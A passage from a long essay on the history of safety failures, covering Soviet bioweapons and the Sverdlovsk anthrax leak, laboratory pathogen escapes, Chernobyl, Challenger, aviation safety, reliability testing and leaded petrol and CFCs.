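The new work went largely to Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. According to *Nuclear blindness*, a study of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, Biopreparat's main purpose was to hide weapons work that only military laboratories had done before. It cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first fifteen years. The military laboratories continued to operate and probably employed another 15,000 people.

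Leitenberg counts between 40 and 50 research and production facilities, spread over several ministries, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight factories were ready to start production if war with the United States seemed likely, and together they could have made thousands of tons of agent within a year. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them. But after nearly twenty years of genetic engineering, the weapons in stock still contained natural strains.

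The Soviet Union hid all this partly behind real civilian work. One factory made influenza vaccine above ground while its staff worked on plague in guarded rooms below. The programme was also more highly classified than nuclear weapons because it was illegal, and few people even on the General Staff knew of it. The Federation of American Scientists quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's judgement that Western intelligence on the subject in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value".

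### How the secret came out

Pasechnik, who directed one of the main research institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. (Leitenberg dates this to late October, Zilinskas to March.) American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev kept denying it existed. Leitenberg says Politburo documents prove with absolute certainty that he knew about it.

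Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the convention, and promised to end it. He left the same military officials in charge. In September 1992 Russia agreed to open its military biological laboratories to visits, but talks on the arrangements had collapsed by 1996, and Leitenberg reported in 2014 that three of the laboratories were still closed. The civilian institutes did open up, and received American and European money to convert to peaceful work. Russian officials have since gone back to saying that the programme was purely defensive.

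The best-known insider is Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992 and published a memoir, *Biohazard*, in 1999. Some of his claims are doubtful. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* repeats his statement that a single missile warhead filled with anthrax could have wiped out the population of New York. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union had any intercontinental missile armed with germs, and his book with Zilinskas says no such system was ever completed. The Los Angeles Times (2007) quoted a critic who said Alibek's information sometimes turned out to be secondhand, and who thought his story about combining the smallpox and Ebola viruses was probably untrue. Alibek told the newspaper he had based those comments on Russian scientific articles. The doubts are about particular weapons, and his general picture of a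 huge illegal programme agrees with what Pasechnik and others said.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk, 1979

The programme had an early warning about accidents. In 1937 Abram Berlin, deputy director of a Soviet military institute, unknowingly infected himself with plague and travelled to Moscow, where he infected two other people. All three died, and the Kremlin moved the institute to an island. Yet in the 1970s the army was producing anthrax inside Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people.

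In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a military plant in the city, Compound 19, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no right to inspect it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, at first considered the meat explanation plausible.

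Meselson was able to investigate after the Soviet Union fell, and he and his colleagues published the results in Science in 1994. They interviewed survivors and the families of the dead, using a list of victims that officials had drawn up to pay compensation. They also had the notes of two local pathologists who had kept their autopsy evidence from the KGB. The team mapped where the victims had been in the daytime, and nearly all had been within a narrow strip running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Farther along the same line, sheep and cows had died in villages up to 50 kilometres away. Airport records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, and contaminated meat would not have caused deaths along the wind's path.

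The team identified 77 patients, of whom 66 died. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting*, which used the outbreak to test a disease-warning system, gives 68 deaths instead. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites Soviet reports of 96 cases and witness estimates of about 105 deaths. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, so nobody is likely to establish the exact number.

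The usual account of how containment failed is that someone removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it before the machines started again. Alibek tells this story in his memoir, but he was not there, and he dates the mistake to the last Friday in March, three days before the wind blew in the direction that fits the map of cases. The filter may well have been the cause, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that the anthrax came from the plant.

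The hazard was well known, because the plant produced anthrax as a weapon to kill people who breathed it in. The city was lucky that the wind was blowing away from its centre. The Soviet government's official record of laboratory safety stayed clean for 13 years because the government lied about what had happened.

### The influenza of 1977

Two years before Sverdlovsk, an influenza virus that had disappeared in 1957 came back and spread around the world. Laboratories in northeastern China isolated it in May 1977, but the Soviet Union reported it first. The illness was mild, and nearly everyone who caught it was 26 or younger, because older people still had immunity from the 1950s.

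Influenza viruses normally change every year, but the H1N1 strain that reappeared in 1977 had hardly changed. In *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, Rozo and Gronvall (2015) compared one of its surface proteins with old samples and found only four differences among 566 amino acids, the units that make up a protein. The virus had almost certainly been stored in a freezer during the intervening years.

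Rozo and Gronvall consider three ways the 1977 influenza virus could have got out. One is a Soviet attack, which would fit the victims' youth, since soldiers are young. At the US Air Force Academy, 76 percent of the cadets fell ill in nine days. But experts do not think the Soviet programme seriously pursued influenza as a weapon.

The most common explanation is a laboratory accident. The World Health Organization ruled this out at the time only because Soviet and Chinese laboratories said they had not worked with the virus recently, if ever. Rozo and Gronvall have a better objection. Nearly identical viruses appeared in three parts of China at almost the same time, which is hard to explain if the outbreak began with one infected worker.

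The 1977 influenza outbreak seems more likely to have come from a vaccine trial that went wrong than from a laboratory accident. An outbreak of swine influenza at an American army base in 1976 had renewed interest in vaccines against such viruses. Many of the 1977 samples grew poorly at higher temperatures, as viruses weakened for live vaccines typically do. The Chinese virologist C. M. Chu told a colleague privately that the outbreak came from trials in which several thousand military recruits received live virus. His remark is weak evidence, but a trial would explain the wide and sudden start of the outbreak better than an accident would. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin* leaves both possibilities open.

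Rozo and Gronvall wrote their paper to show that the episode has little bearing on gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. They thank Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a leading practitioner of that research, for his comments. Their point is fair but narrow. If they are right about the cause, the failed safeguard was a built-in limit, because a virus that people thought they had weakened, or thought safe enough to give to recruits, spread around the world. If they are wrong, containment failed. Either way, the hazard was known, and people probably started a pandemic by accident.

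### Smallpox, SARS and foot-and-mouth

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with smallpox and died the next month. The world's last natural case had occurred in Somalia almost a year earlier. Parker worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. The laboratory's head, Henry Bedson, killed himself before she died.

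A government inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled up a badly maintained service duct. When prosecutors took the university to court over safety, expert witnesses said this was unlikely, and the court acquitted the university. The virus had clearly escaped, but nobody knows exactly how. In 1966 an outbreak of a milder form of smallpox had also begun with a photographer at the same medical school.

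The Birmingham smallpox outbreak led laboratories around the world to give up or destroy their samples of the virus until, officially, only two collections remained, one in the United States and one in Russia. The Russian collection moved in 1994 to an institute in Siberia that had once belonged to Biopreparat.

SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed about 770 people, is a different kind of test because the virus was new. By July 2003 health officials had stopped the epidemic with isolation and quarantine. The virus then infected people in or through laboratories three times in nine months. The figures for people exposed and infected come from a review by Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*. The safety levels come from *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* and run from 1 to 4, like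 the P1 to P4 of the recombinant DNA rules.

| Place and date | Laboratory's safety level | People exposed | People infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, August 2003 | 3 | 84 | 1 |
| Taiwan, December 2003 | 4 | 74 | 1 |
| Beijing, April 2004 | 3 | 747 | 11 |

The Singapore student who caught SARS was studying a different virus, but the sample was contaminated with SARS. The Taiwanese researcher had cleaned up a spill without proper protection. In Beijing, staff worked in an ordinary laboratory with SARS virus that they thought was dead. An infected student passed the virus to her mother, who died, and to a nurse, who infected others. Most accounts give nine infections in Beijing. Quarantine stopped the outbreak after the laboratory's own safeguards had failed. SARS was easier to stop this way than many viruses because people rarely passed it on before they were visibly ill.

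In August 2007, the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease leaked from old, damaged drains at Pirbright in southern England and reached nearby farms. A government animal-disease institute and a vaccine company shared the site. The disease is harmless to people but ruinous for farmers. People at Pirbright had known for years that the drains needed work, but a disagreement over who should pay, rather than the pressure of a war or a race, had held up the repairs.

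### The American lapses of 2014

The three lapses of 2014 that Gallagher cites happened in some of the best-funded laboratories in the world. In June, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), America's public health agency, sent anthrax they wrongly believed they had killed to laboratories not equipped for live anthrax. The mislabelled influenza had gone to a government poultry laboratory in January. Staff there discovered the problem after their chickens died, but the CDC's director did not hear about it until July. Also in July, workers clearing a storage room near Washington found the smallpox vials, some of which still contained live virus.

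Nobody fell ill in any of the three cases. In the first two, containment failed because the people receiving the samples did not know what was in them. The third case, the vials, was a failure of access control. They should not have been there under the arrangements made after Birmingham, but restricting samples to a list of authorised laboratories does not remove a box that everyone has forgotten.

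The CDC's anthrax mistake in 2014 had also been made before. The 2004 outbreak in Beijing happened after laboratory staff wrongly trusted that a virus was dead. In 2015 it emerged that an American army laboratory at Dugway, Utah, had been sending live anthrax to other laboratories, again because its staff thought they had killed it. All three institutions had written procedures, and the hazard was well known.

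### How many escapes?

Blacksell and colleagues tried to count all laboratory infections and escapes from January 2000 to September 2021. They searched medical journals and three public databases for reports in English, Chinese and German, and two of them checked each other's results. They found 309 laboratory infections with 51 kinds of germ, and eight deaths. The most common recorded cause was that someone had not followed procedures correctly, which accounted for 69 percent of all the infections. They also found 16 escapes, 12 of which went beyond the building.

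The worst event in the review happened at a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, and is not counted in the 309 laboratory infections. In 2019 the factory used expired disinfectant and released *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long, feverish illness. It infected 10,528 people, about 34 times the total for laboratory infections. Most escapes did little or no harm, so the average harm per escape would be a poor predictor of the harm from the next one.

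The true number of infections is certainly higher. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309, more likely because it reports more of its infections than because its laboratories are less careful. The review found three Canadian infections in almost 22 years, but *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine in six years, a rate about eleven times as high. A newer review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, extends the period to 2024 and finds 712 infections. Three more years can't explain such a large increase, so much of it must come from a different search.

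The gaps have several causes. No worldwide system requires laboratories to report infections, and *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* points out that the published cases depend on laboratories reporting themselves. Secret programmes report nothing, and doctors may mistake a laboratory infection for one caught elsewhere.

Some evidence is more encouraging. A 1951 survey of about 5,000 American laboratories found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths, far more than the recent review found worldwide. Blacksell and colleagues think better practice may have reduced the number, but they consider the comparison crude, and surveying laboratories directly tends to find more infections than searching journals. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories working with the most dangerous germs sent the CDC 639 reports of possible releases. According to *Containing the accidental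 laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, only 11 of these involved an infection, and none of the infections was fatal or spread to anyone else.

That is a good result, but by the rule of three, the chance that a reported release would start an outbreak could still be as high as about one in 200. Many of the germs on the CDC's list, such as anthrax, do not spread from person to person, so the upper limit is higher for those that do.

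### "Accidental or intentional"

Kurzweil's claim of 39 years without significant problems was about recombinant DNA. Most of the escapes above do not contradict it, because the germs were natural. Even the anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk was not genetically engineered.

His claim about accidents is nearly right. Blacksell and colleagues list 13 laboratory infections with vaccinia, the virus used in smallpox vaccine. Nine came from needle injuries, which they attribute to needles carrying genetically engineered versions of the virus. None was fatal. These documented infections with recombinant organisms disprove the popular claim that there have been no incidents at all, but it would be an exaggeration to call them significant.

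Kurzweil's claim about intentional problems is much harder to defend. The Soviet Union spent nearly two decades applying genetic engineering to weapons, and Russia had admitted to the programme 22 years before he wrote. His sentence is true only if an illegal weapons programme doesn't count as a problem until someone uses the weapons. The Asilomar rules did not cover weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors.

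The escapes also matter to his argument because the rules he held up as a model depended heavily on containment. Since then, containment has kept failing against germs that scientists understand well, in rich and poor countries and in laboratories at every level of security. The failures are usually small and most germs don't spread far, but a hazard that must never escape even once would need something more reliable.

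COVID-19 would be the largest case if the virus came out of research in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the first known infections appeared. Nobody has established whether it did or whether it passed to people from animals. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a research origin was more likely. That June, an expert group advising the World Health Organization reported that most of the published evidence pointed to animals, but that it could not exclude a laboratory accident. The group had asked China for genetic data from early patients, more information about the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, and details of work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories, but China had not supplied them.

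## What accidents taught about safety engineering, 1979–2024

Laboratories in China and the United States repeatedly made the same mistake of assuming that live germs were dead. Henry Petroski, a civil engineer at Duke University, thought engineering becomes safe when people learn from such failures. In *To Engineer Is Human* (1985), he treated every new design as a hypothesis that the structure will stand. A collapse refutes the hypothesis, and engineers can learn from it what they overlooked. They learn much less from a bridge that stays up, because it may have a large margin of strength or hardly any.

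Petroski also thought that success makes engineers careless. When one type of bridge keeps standing, designers make the next ones longer, lighter and cheaper until one falls down. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had an unusually slender deck, and a moderate wind twisted it apart in November 1940, four months after it opened. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, but designers had stopped worrying about it. Petroski took up an observation by Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker that major bridge disasters had occurred about thirty years apart since 1847, roughly the time it takes a generation of engineers to retire. With only five cases, this could be a coincidence.

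If Petroski is right, a safeguard becomes trustworthy after people have seen similar ones fail and corrected them, and it stays so until somebody extends the design too far. Society can tolerate learning this way when each failure destroys one bridge.

### Civil aviation

Airlines are the best case for Petroski's view. In 1929 there were 51 fatal commercial crashes, about one for every million miles flown. At that rate there would be more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year today, according to an LSE book review. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, estimated that a passenger's risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement.

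Crash investigations produced much of this knowledge. In 1954 two Comets, the first model of jet airliner, broke up in flight within three months of each other. British investigators put a whole fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it, simulating thousands of flights, until the metal cracked at the corner of a window. The manufacturer had tested for this kind of metal fatigue, but on a section that earlier tests had accidentally strengthened. Once the investigators had found the flaw, other manufacturers could avoid it.

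Airlines also learned to study near misses. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and barely missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report such incidents confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

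Some accidents reveal that a widely held belief was wrong. In April 1988 part of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 over Hawaii, killing a flight attendant. Many tiny cracks around the rivets had joined up, whereas engineers had expected a crack to open a small flap and let the air out gently. The sociologist of technology John Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, calls this an "epistemic accident", one that happens because a reasonable belief turns out to be false. He argues that nobody can foresee all such accidents, however careful they are. Official investigators also blamed the airline for poor inspections, so Aloha is not a pure example.

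Even in aviation, people can diagnose a fault and fail to act in time. Boeing rushed the 737 MAX's development to compete with a new Airbus. The plane included software that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. A false reading led to a crash in Indonesia in October 2018 that killed 189 people. American regulators then estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more such crashes over its lifetime if the software wasn't fixed, but they let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people.

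In January 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX in flight because factory workers had left out the bolts that held it. Nobody died, but Downer points out in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that anyone sitting beside the hole would probably have been killed.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that learning from failures was enough. According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, he had never thought about industrial accidents until a government commission asked him to help investigate the one at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania.

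Early on 28 March 1979 the pumps that supplied the plant's steam generators with water stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the pumps' valves closed. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open, and cooling water poured out. A control-room light seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Another instrument made it look as if the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, as they had been trained to do. After about two hours a newly arrived colleague worked out that the relief valve was open and stopped the leak. More than half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radioactivity escaped.

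Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* counts four failures, any of which the operators could have handled easily on its own. From cases like this, Perrow concluded that two properties make a system dangerous. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. *Tight coupling* means that one failure quickly leads to another, with no slack in which to stop and think. He sorted systems by both:

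| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Most manufacturing | Dams, railways |
| Complex interactions | Universities | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, recombinant DNA |

Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody anticipated. He called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare. He argued that more safeguards may not help, because they add complexity and so can create new kinds of accident. He wanted society to abandon some technologies or redesign them completely.

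He also saw a dilemma for managers. Tight coupling calls for central control and instant obedience, but complexity calls for people on the spot who can improvise, and an organisation would find it hard to have both.

Few accidents fit Perrow's theory. By his own account, better decisions could have prevented the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters, as well as the 1984 leak from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Even Three Mile Island is a doubtful example. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at a similar reactor in Ohio, and the operators had made the same mistake. An engineer at the manufacturer asked for clearer instructions, but these never reached Three Mile Island.

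Aircraft are a problem for the theory too, because Perrow put them in the most dangerous group and they became extremely safe. He replies that engineers can move a system out of that group. Jet engines, for example, are simpler than the piston engines they replaced. His reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since anyone can reclassify a system that turns out to be safe.

His point about luck is easier to check. After Bhopal, the American government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that had the potential to be as deadly. None killed as many people, because a disaster on that scale also requires people living nearby, wind that blows the chemicals toward them and no warning.

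### Organisations that rarely fail

At Berkeley, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. They spent time with air traffic controllers and on US Navy aircraft carriers, where jets land on a moving deck about a minute apart and many of the crew are barely out of school.

They found that these organisations had largely solved Perrow's dilemma by switching between two ways of working. A carrier normally runs on rank, but during landings even the most junior sailor who sees a danger can stop the operation. When a controller has too many aircraft to handle, colleagues gather round to watch for conflicts. Both organisations train constantly and encourage people to report their own mistakes.

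However, the researchers had chosen organisations with good records, so they could not show that organisations with the same habits never fail. Carrier crews and air traffic controllers also get an unusual amount of practice. A carrier crew handles thousands of landings a year and sees at once when one goes wrong.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He tested them against the record of the American nuclear forces, which had plenty of money and discipline but could not practise a nuclear war. He had expected the high-reliability theory to do better, but he changed his mind after finding near misses in the archives.

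On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm system was miswired at another base, Volk Field in Wisconsin, so the signal there ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots had reason to think that a war had started. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

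Sagan found a similar danger in the bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968. It had been monitoring a radar station that gave early warning of Soviet missiles, as a backup to the station's own communications. If it had crashed into the station and one of its bombs had exploded, commanders could have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

*Accidents, Normal*, which Perrow himself wrote, treats Sagan's book as a victory for Perrow. La Porte answered that his group had never promised perfect safety, and at Volk Field somebody caught the error in time. Sagan has the stronger argument about learning. He found that the armed services often hid near misses or described them as proof that the system worked, which kept them from learning from near misses as airlines did.

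The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower kind of failure in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the design allowed no damage to them. Hot gas damaged one on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the damage, decided the safety margin was still sufficient and accepted it. Later damage then looked normal, even when it was slightly worse. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*.

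On 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching the shuttle Challenger in cold weather, because cold stiffened the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers overruled them. The next morning the shuttle broke apart and all seven astronauts died. Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Their mistake was to apply those rules to a risk they had come to accept after years of successful flights.

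Before the Challenger accident in 1986, the space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a risk as high as about 12 percent per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, reported that NASA managers put the risk at one in 100,000 and working engineers closer to one in 100. When the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two crews in 135 flights, or one in 68.

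### How an emergency shutdown helped to destroy Chernobyl

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine were running a safety test to see whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over.

The Chernobyl reactor used graphite to slow neutrons, as Fermi's had, but used water for cooling. Water also absorbs neutrons, so when some of it turned to steam, more neutrons were left to split atoms and the reaction sped up. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, losing all the water could add four or five times the delayed-neutron share to k, the multiplication factor. An excess of one such share is enough to make a reactor's power grow too fast to control.

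The emergency shutdown was supposed to drop neutron-absorbing rods into the core. It went wrong in these steps:

1. Reactor power had fallen far below the planned level, and xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, was building up. The operators withdrew most of the rods to compensate. World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* gives the remaining margin as the equivalent of 8 rods, when the rules required at least 15.
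2. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod, to keep water out of the channel when the rod was up. With the rod fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it.
3. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency button and the rods started down. At the bottom of the core, graphite pushed out the water. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does, so the reaction there sped up.
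4. The absorbers were entering at the top, but the core was 7 metres high and its two halves were behaving almost like separate reactors. The absorbers did little to slow the lower half.
5. The extra heat turned more water into steam, which sped up the reaction further. The rods jammed partway down, and explosions destroyed the reactor.

The rods needed 18 seconds to travel the full height of the core, moving at about 0.4 metres per second. At that speed the graphite would take about three seconds to push out the lower 1.25 metres of water. The alarms for a runaway rise in power came on at 01:23:43, according to Nuclear Engineering International, three seconds after the operator pressed the button.

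The match is suggestive, but experts still disagree about what started the runaway. Some think it began when the slowing pumps let the water boil, and the rods only made it worse. The IAEA's advisers declined to choose, though they wrote that the shutdown "may well have been the decisive contributory factor". Either way, the shutdown system was too slow for a reactor that could run away within seconds.

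Engineers had found the problem with the rods in 1983, at a reactor of the same type in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes, but made none. People apparently thought the conditions that would trigger it would never occur. The rule about keeping 15 rods in the core dated from an accident near Leningrad in 1975, but according to a former operator's account in Nuclear Engineering International, the staff thought it was only for spreading power evenly through the core. In August 1986 Soviet experts blamed the operators, and the IAEA's advisers found this plausible. The advisers withdrew much of the criticism six years later.

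### How long a test would have to run

Testing could not have shown such a reactor to be safe enough, because testing for very rare failures takes too long. Regulators want a catastrophic fault in an airliner's systems to occur less than once in a billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this standard leaves about a 10 percent chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

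Engineers would need about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a device meets this target, by the rule of three. That is about 340,000 years for one unit, or 340 years for a thousand units tested at once. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) uses a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, it would take 1.14 million years on average just to see the first failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000.

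Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the device has run for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

T ÷ (T + t).

Setting t equal to T gives one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify even odds of surviving the next thousand, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of lasting a million more. Confidence in the million hours must come from other evidence, such as an understanding of how the device works.

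They also consider trust in a method of building things. If a method has succeeded all n times it was used, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 percent chance of failure. Even this estimate assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, and nobody has a good measure of resemblance for software.

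Backups are the usual solution, but they have to fail independently of each other, like the two strong links in a nuclear weapon. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this for software by having 27 versions of a program written separately and running each on a million test cases. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because different programmers find the same things difficult.

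Even a long test may not reveal that programs tend to fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. If the true rate were once in 10 million hours, more than 300 times higher, a century of testing would probably still not produce a joint failure.

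Hardware can have the same weakness. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) begins with a British Airways jumbo jet that flew into volcanic ash over Indonesia in June 1982. The plane could fly without one or two of its four engines, but the ash stopped all four. The crew glided down and restarted them.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer systems that do not need such extreme reliability. British guidelines for nuclear plants, for example, told designers never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Engineers can check that figure by running about 30,000 trials without a failure. Other safeguards have to provide the rest of the protection.

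### Predicted and actual reactor accidents

Since nobody can run a reactor for 100,000 years, engineers estimate the chance of a severe accident by listing the ways in which parts could fail and combining the probabilities. In 1975 an American government study led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. (One reactor running for one year is a reactor-year.)

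By 2024 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so Rasmussen's rate would predict about one melted core. The best-known accidents badly damaged five cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. A single tsunami caused all three Japanese failures, so it is fairer to count three accidents. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of three or more is about 8 percent. Later studies put the rate for many reactors nearer one in 100,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, the chance would be about 0.1 percent.

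This comparison is unfair to Rasmussen in one respect, because his team analysed two American reactors. American plants have had one such accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At his rate, the expected number would be 0.25, and the chance of at least one would be more than a fifth. His estimate could be right for the plants he studied, but it would have been a poor guide to the world's reactors, some of which had flaws his calculation did not include.

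The tsunami at Fukushima flooded the backup generators, so they failed together. The owner's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, far higher than the plant could withstand. The company asked for more studies and did not build a higher wall.

### What long service can show

Airliners achieve such low failure rates, which is puzzling if testing can't establish them. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer 2017) argues that engineers know airliners are reliable from their service record, which is informative because designs change slowly. *Rational Accidents* (Downer 2024) extends the argument to other technologies whose failure would be catastrophic. Reactors are few and varied, so their service records are much less informative, and calculation can't make up for this because it rests on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

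Some rough arithmetic supports him. Regulators assumed about 100 possible catastrophic faults and set a limit of one in a billion hours for each, which makes the target for the whole aircraft one in 10 million hours. By the rule of three, 30 million hours without a catastrophic failure would demonstrate that. A popular model with 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, reaches that total in two years. Demonstrating a rate of one core melt in 100,000 reactor-years would take 300,000 reactor-years without a melt. The world's 400 or so reactors would need 750 years to reach that total, even if they were identical.

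One objection is that airliners have sometimes changed a great deal without becoming dangerous. The Airbus A320 of 1988 was the first airliner to put computers fully in charge of passing on the pilot's commands. Johnson and Butler cite, in *Design for Validation*, a British regulator's admission that nobody could fully verify its software. Several A320s crashed in the early years, mostly for reasons other than software, and the model became one of the safest in service. Downer can reply that people learned this only afterwards, but repeated successes of this kind are some evidence that engineers' judgement is better than their tests can prove. The 737 MAX supports Downer, because a fairly small change to a design flown since the 1960s made its long record misleading.

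Engineers don't always need a failure rate, because they can sometimes remove the cause of a hazard they understand. After Chernobyl, Soviet engineers changed the control rods and the fuel to reduce the effects that had destroyed the reactor. Russia still runs several reactors of that type, and none has had a similar accident. This approach can work well against a known hazard, but it offers little protection against a mechanism that nobody has discovered.

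Reactors could also become more like aircraft. The Breakthrough Institute's *Wide-Body Aircraft* recommends much smaller reactors so that manufacturers can learn by building many of them. Its argument is about cost, but thousands of identical reactors would also build up a service record much faster, although the first few hundred would still have to run without one.

### Leaded petrol and CFCs

Accident investigation works best when the harm is sudden and visible. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, developed two products that caused harm slowly.

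In 1921 Midgley found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and Midgley himself needed time off in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the compound at a refinery in New Jersey. Midgley then rubbed it on his hands in front of reporters and said he could do so every day without harm.

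Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned in 1925 that lead from exhausts would slowly poison the public. A government committee found no good reason for a ban but called for further study. Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the lead and car industries, did much of that research. For about forty years he argued that lead in the body was natural and harmless below a certain level. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that people's exposure was far above natural levels. The United States began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars.

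The experts in this case foresaw the hazard, and after the deaths, factories improved their ventilation to protect workers. But the industry still sold the product to the public, and the scientist with the most data worked for the companies selling it.

Midgley's other product was meant to make people safer. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases that could poison a family or catch fire. In 1928 his team found a replacement among the chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, that was neither flammable nor poisonous. In 1930 he demonstrated this by inhaling some and using it to blow out a candle. The tests were sound, but they covered only dangers to people near the gas. James Lovelock later found CFCs throughout the atmosphere, and in 1973 he wrote that they posed "no conceivable hazard".

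In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to CFCs in the atmosphere. The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also lets them last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet light.

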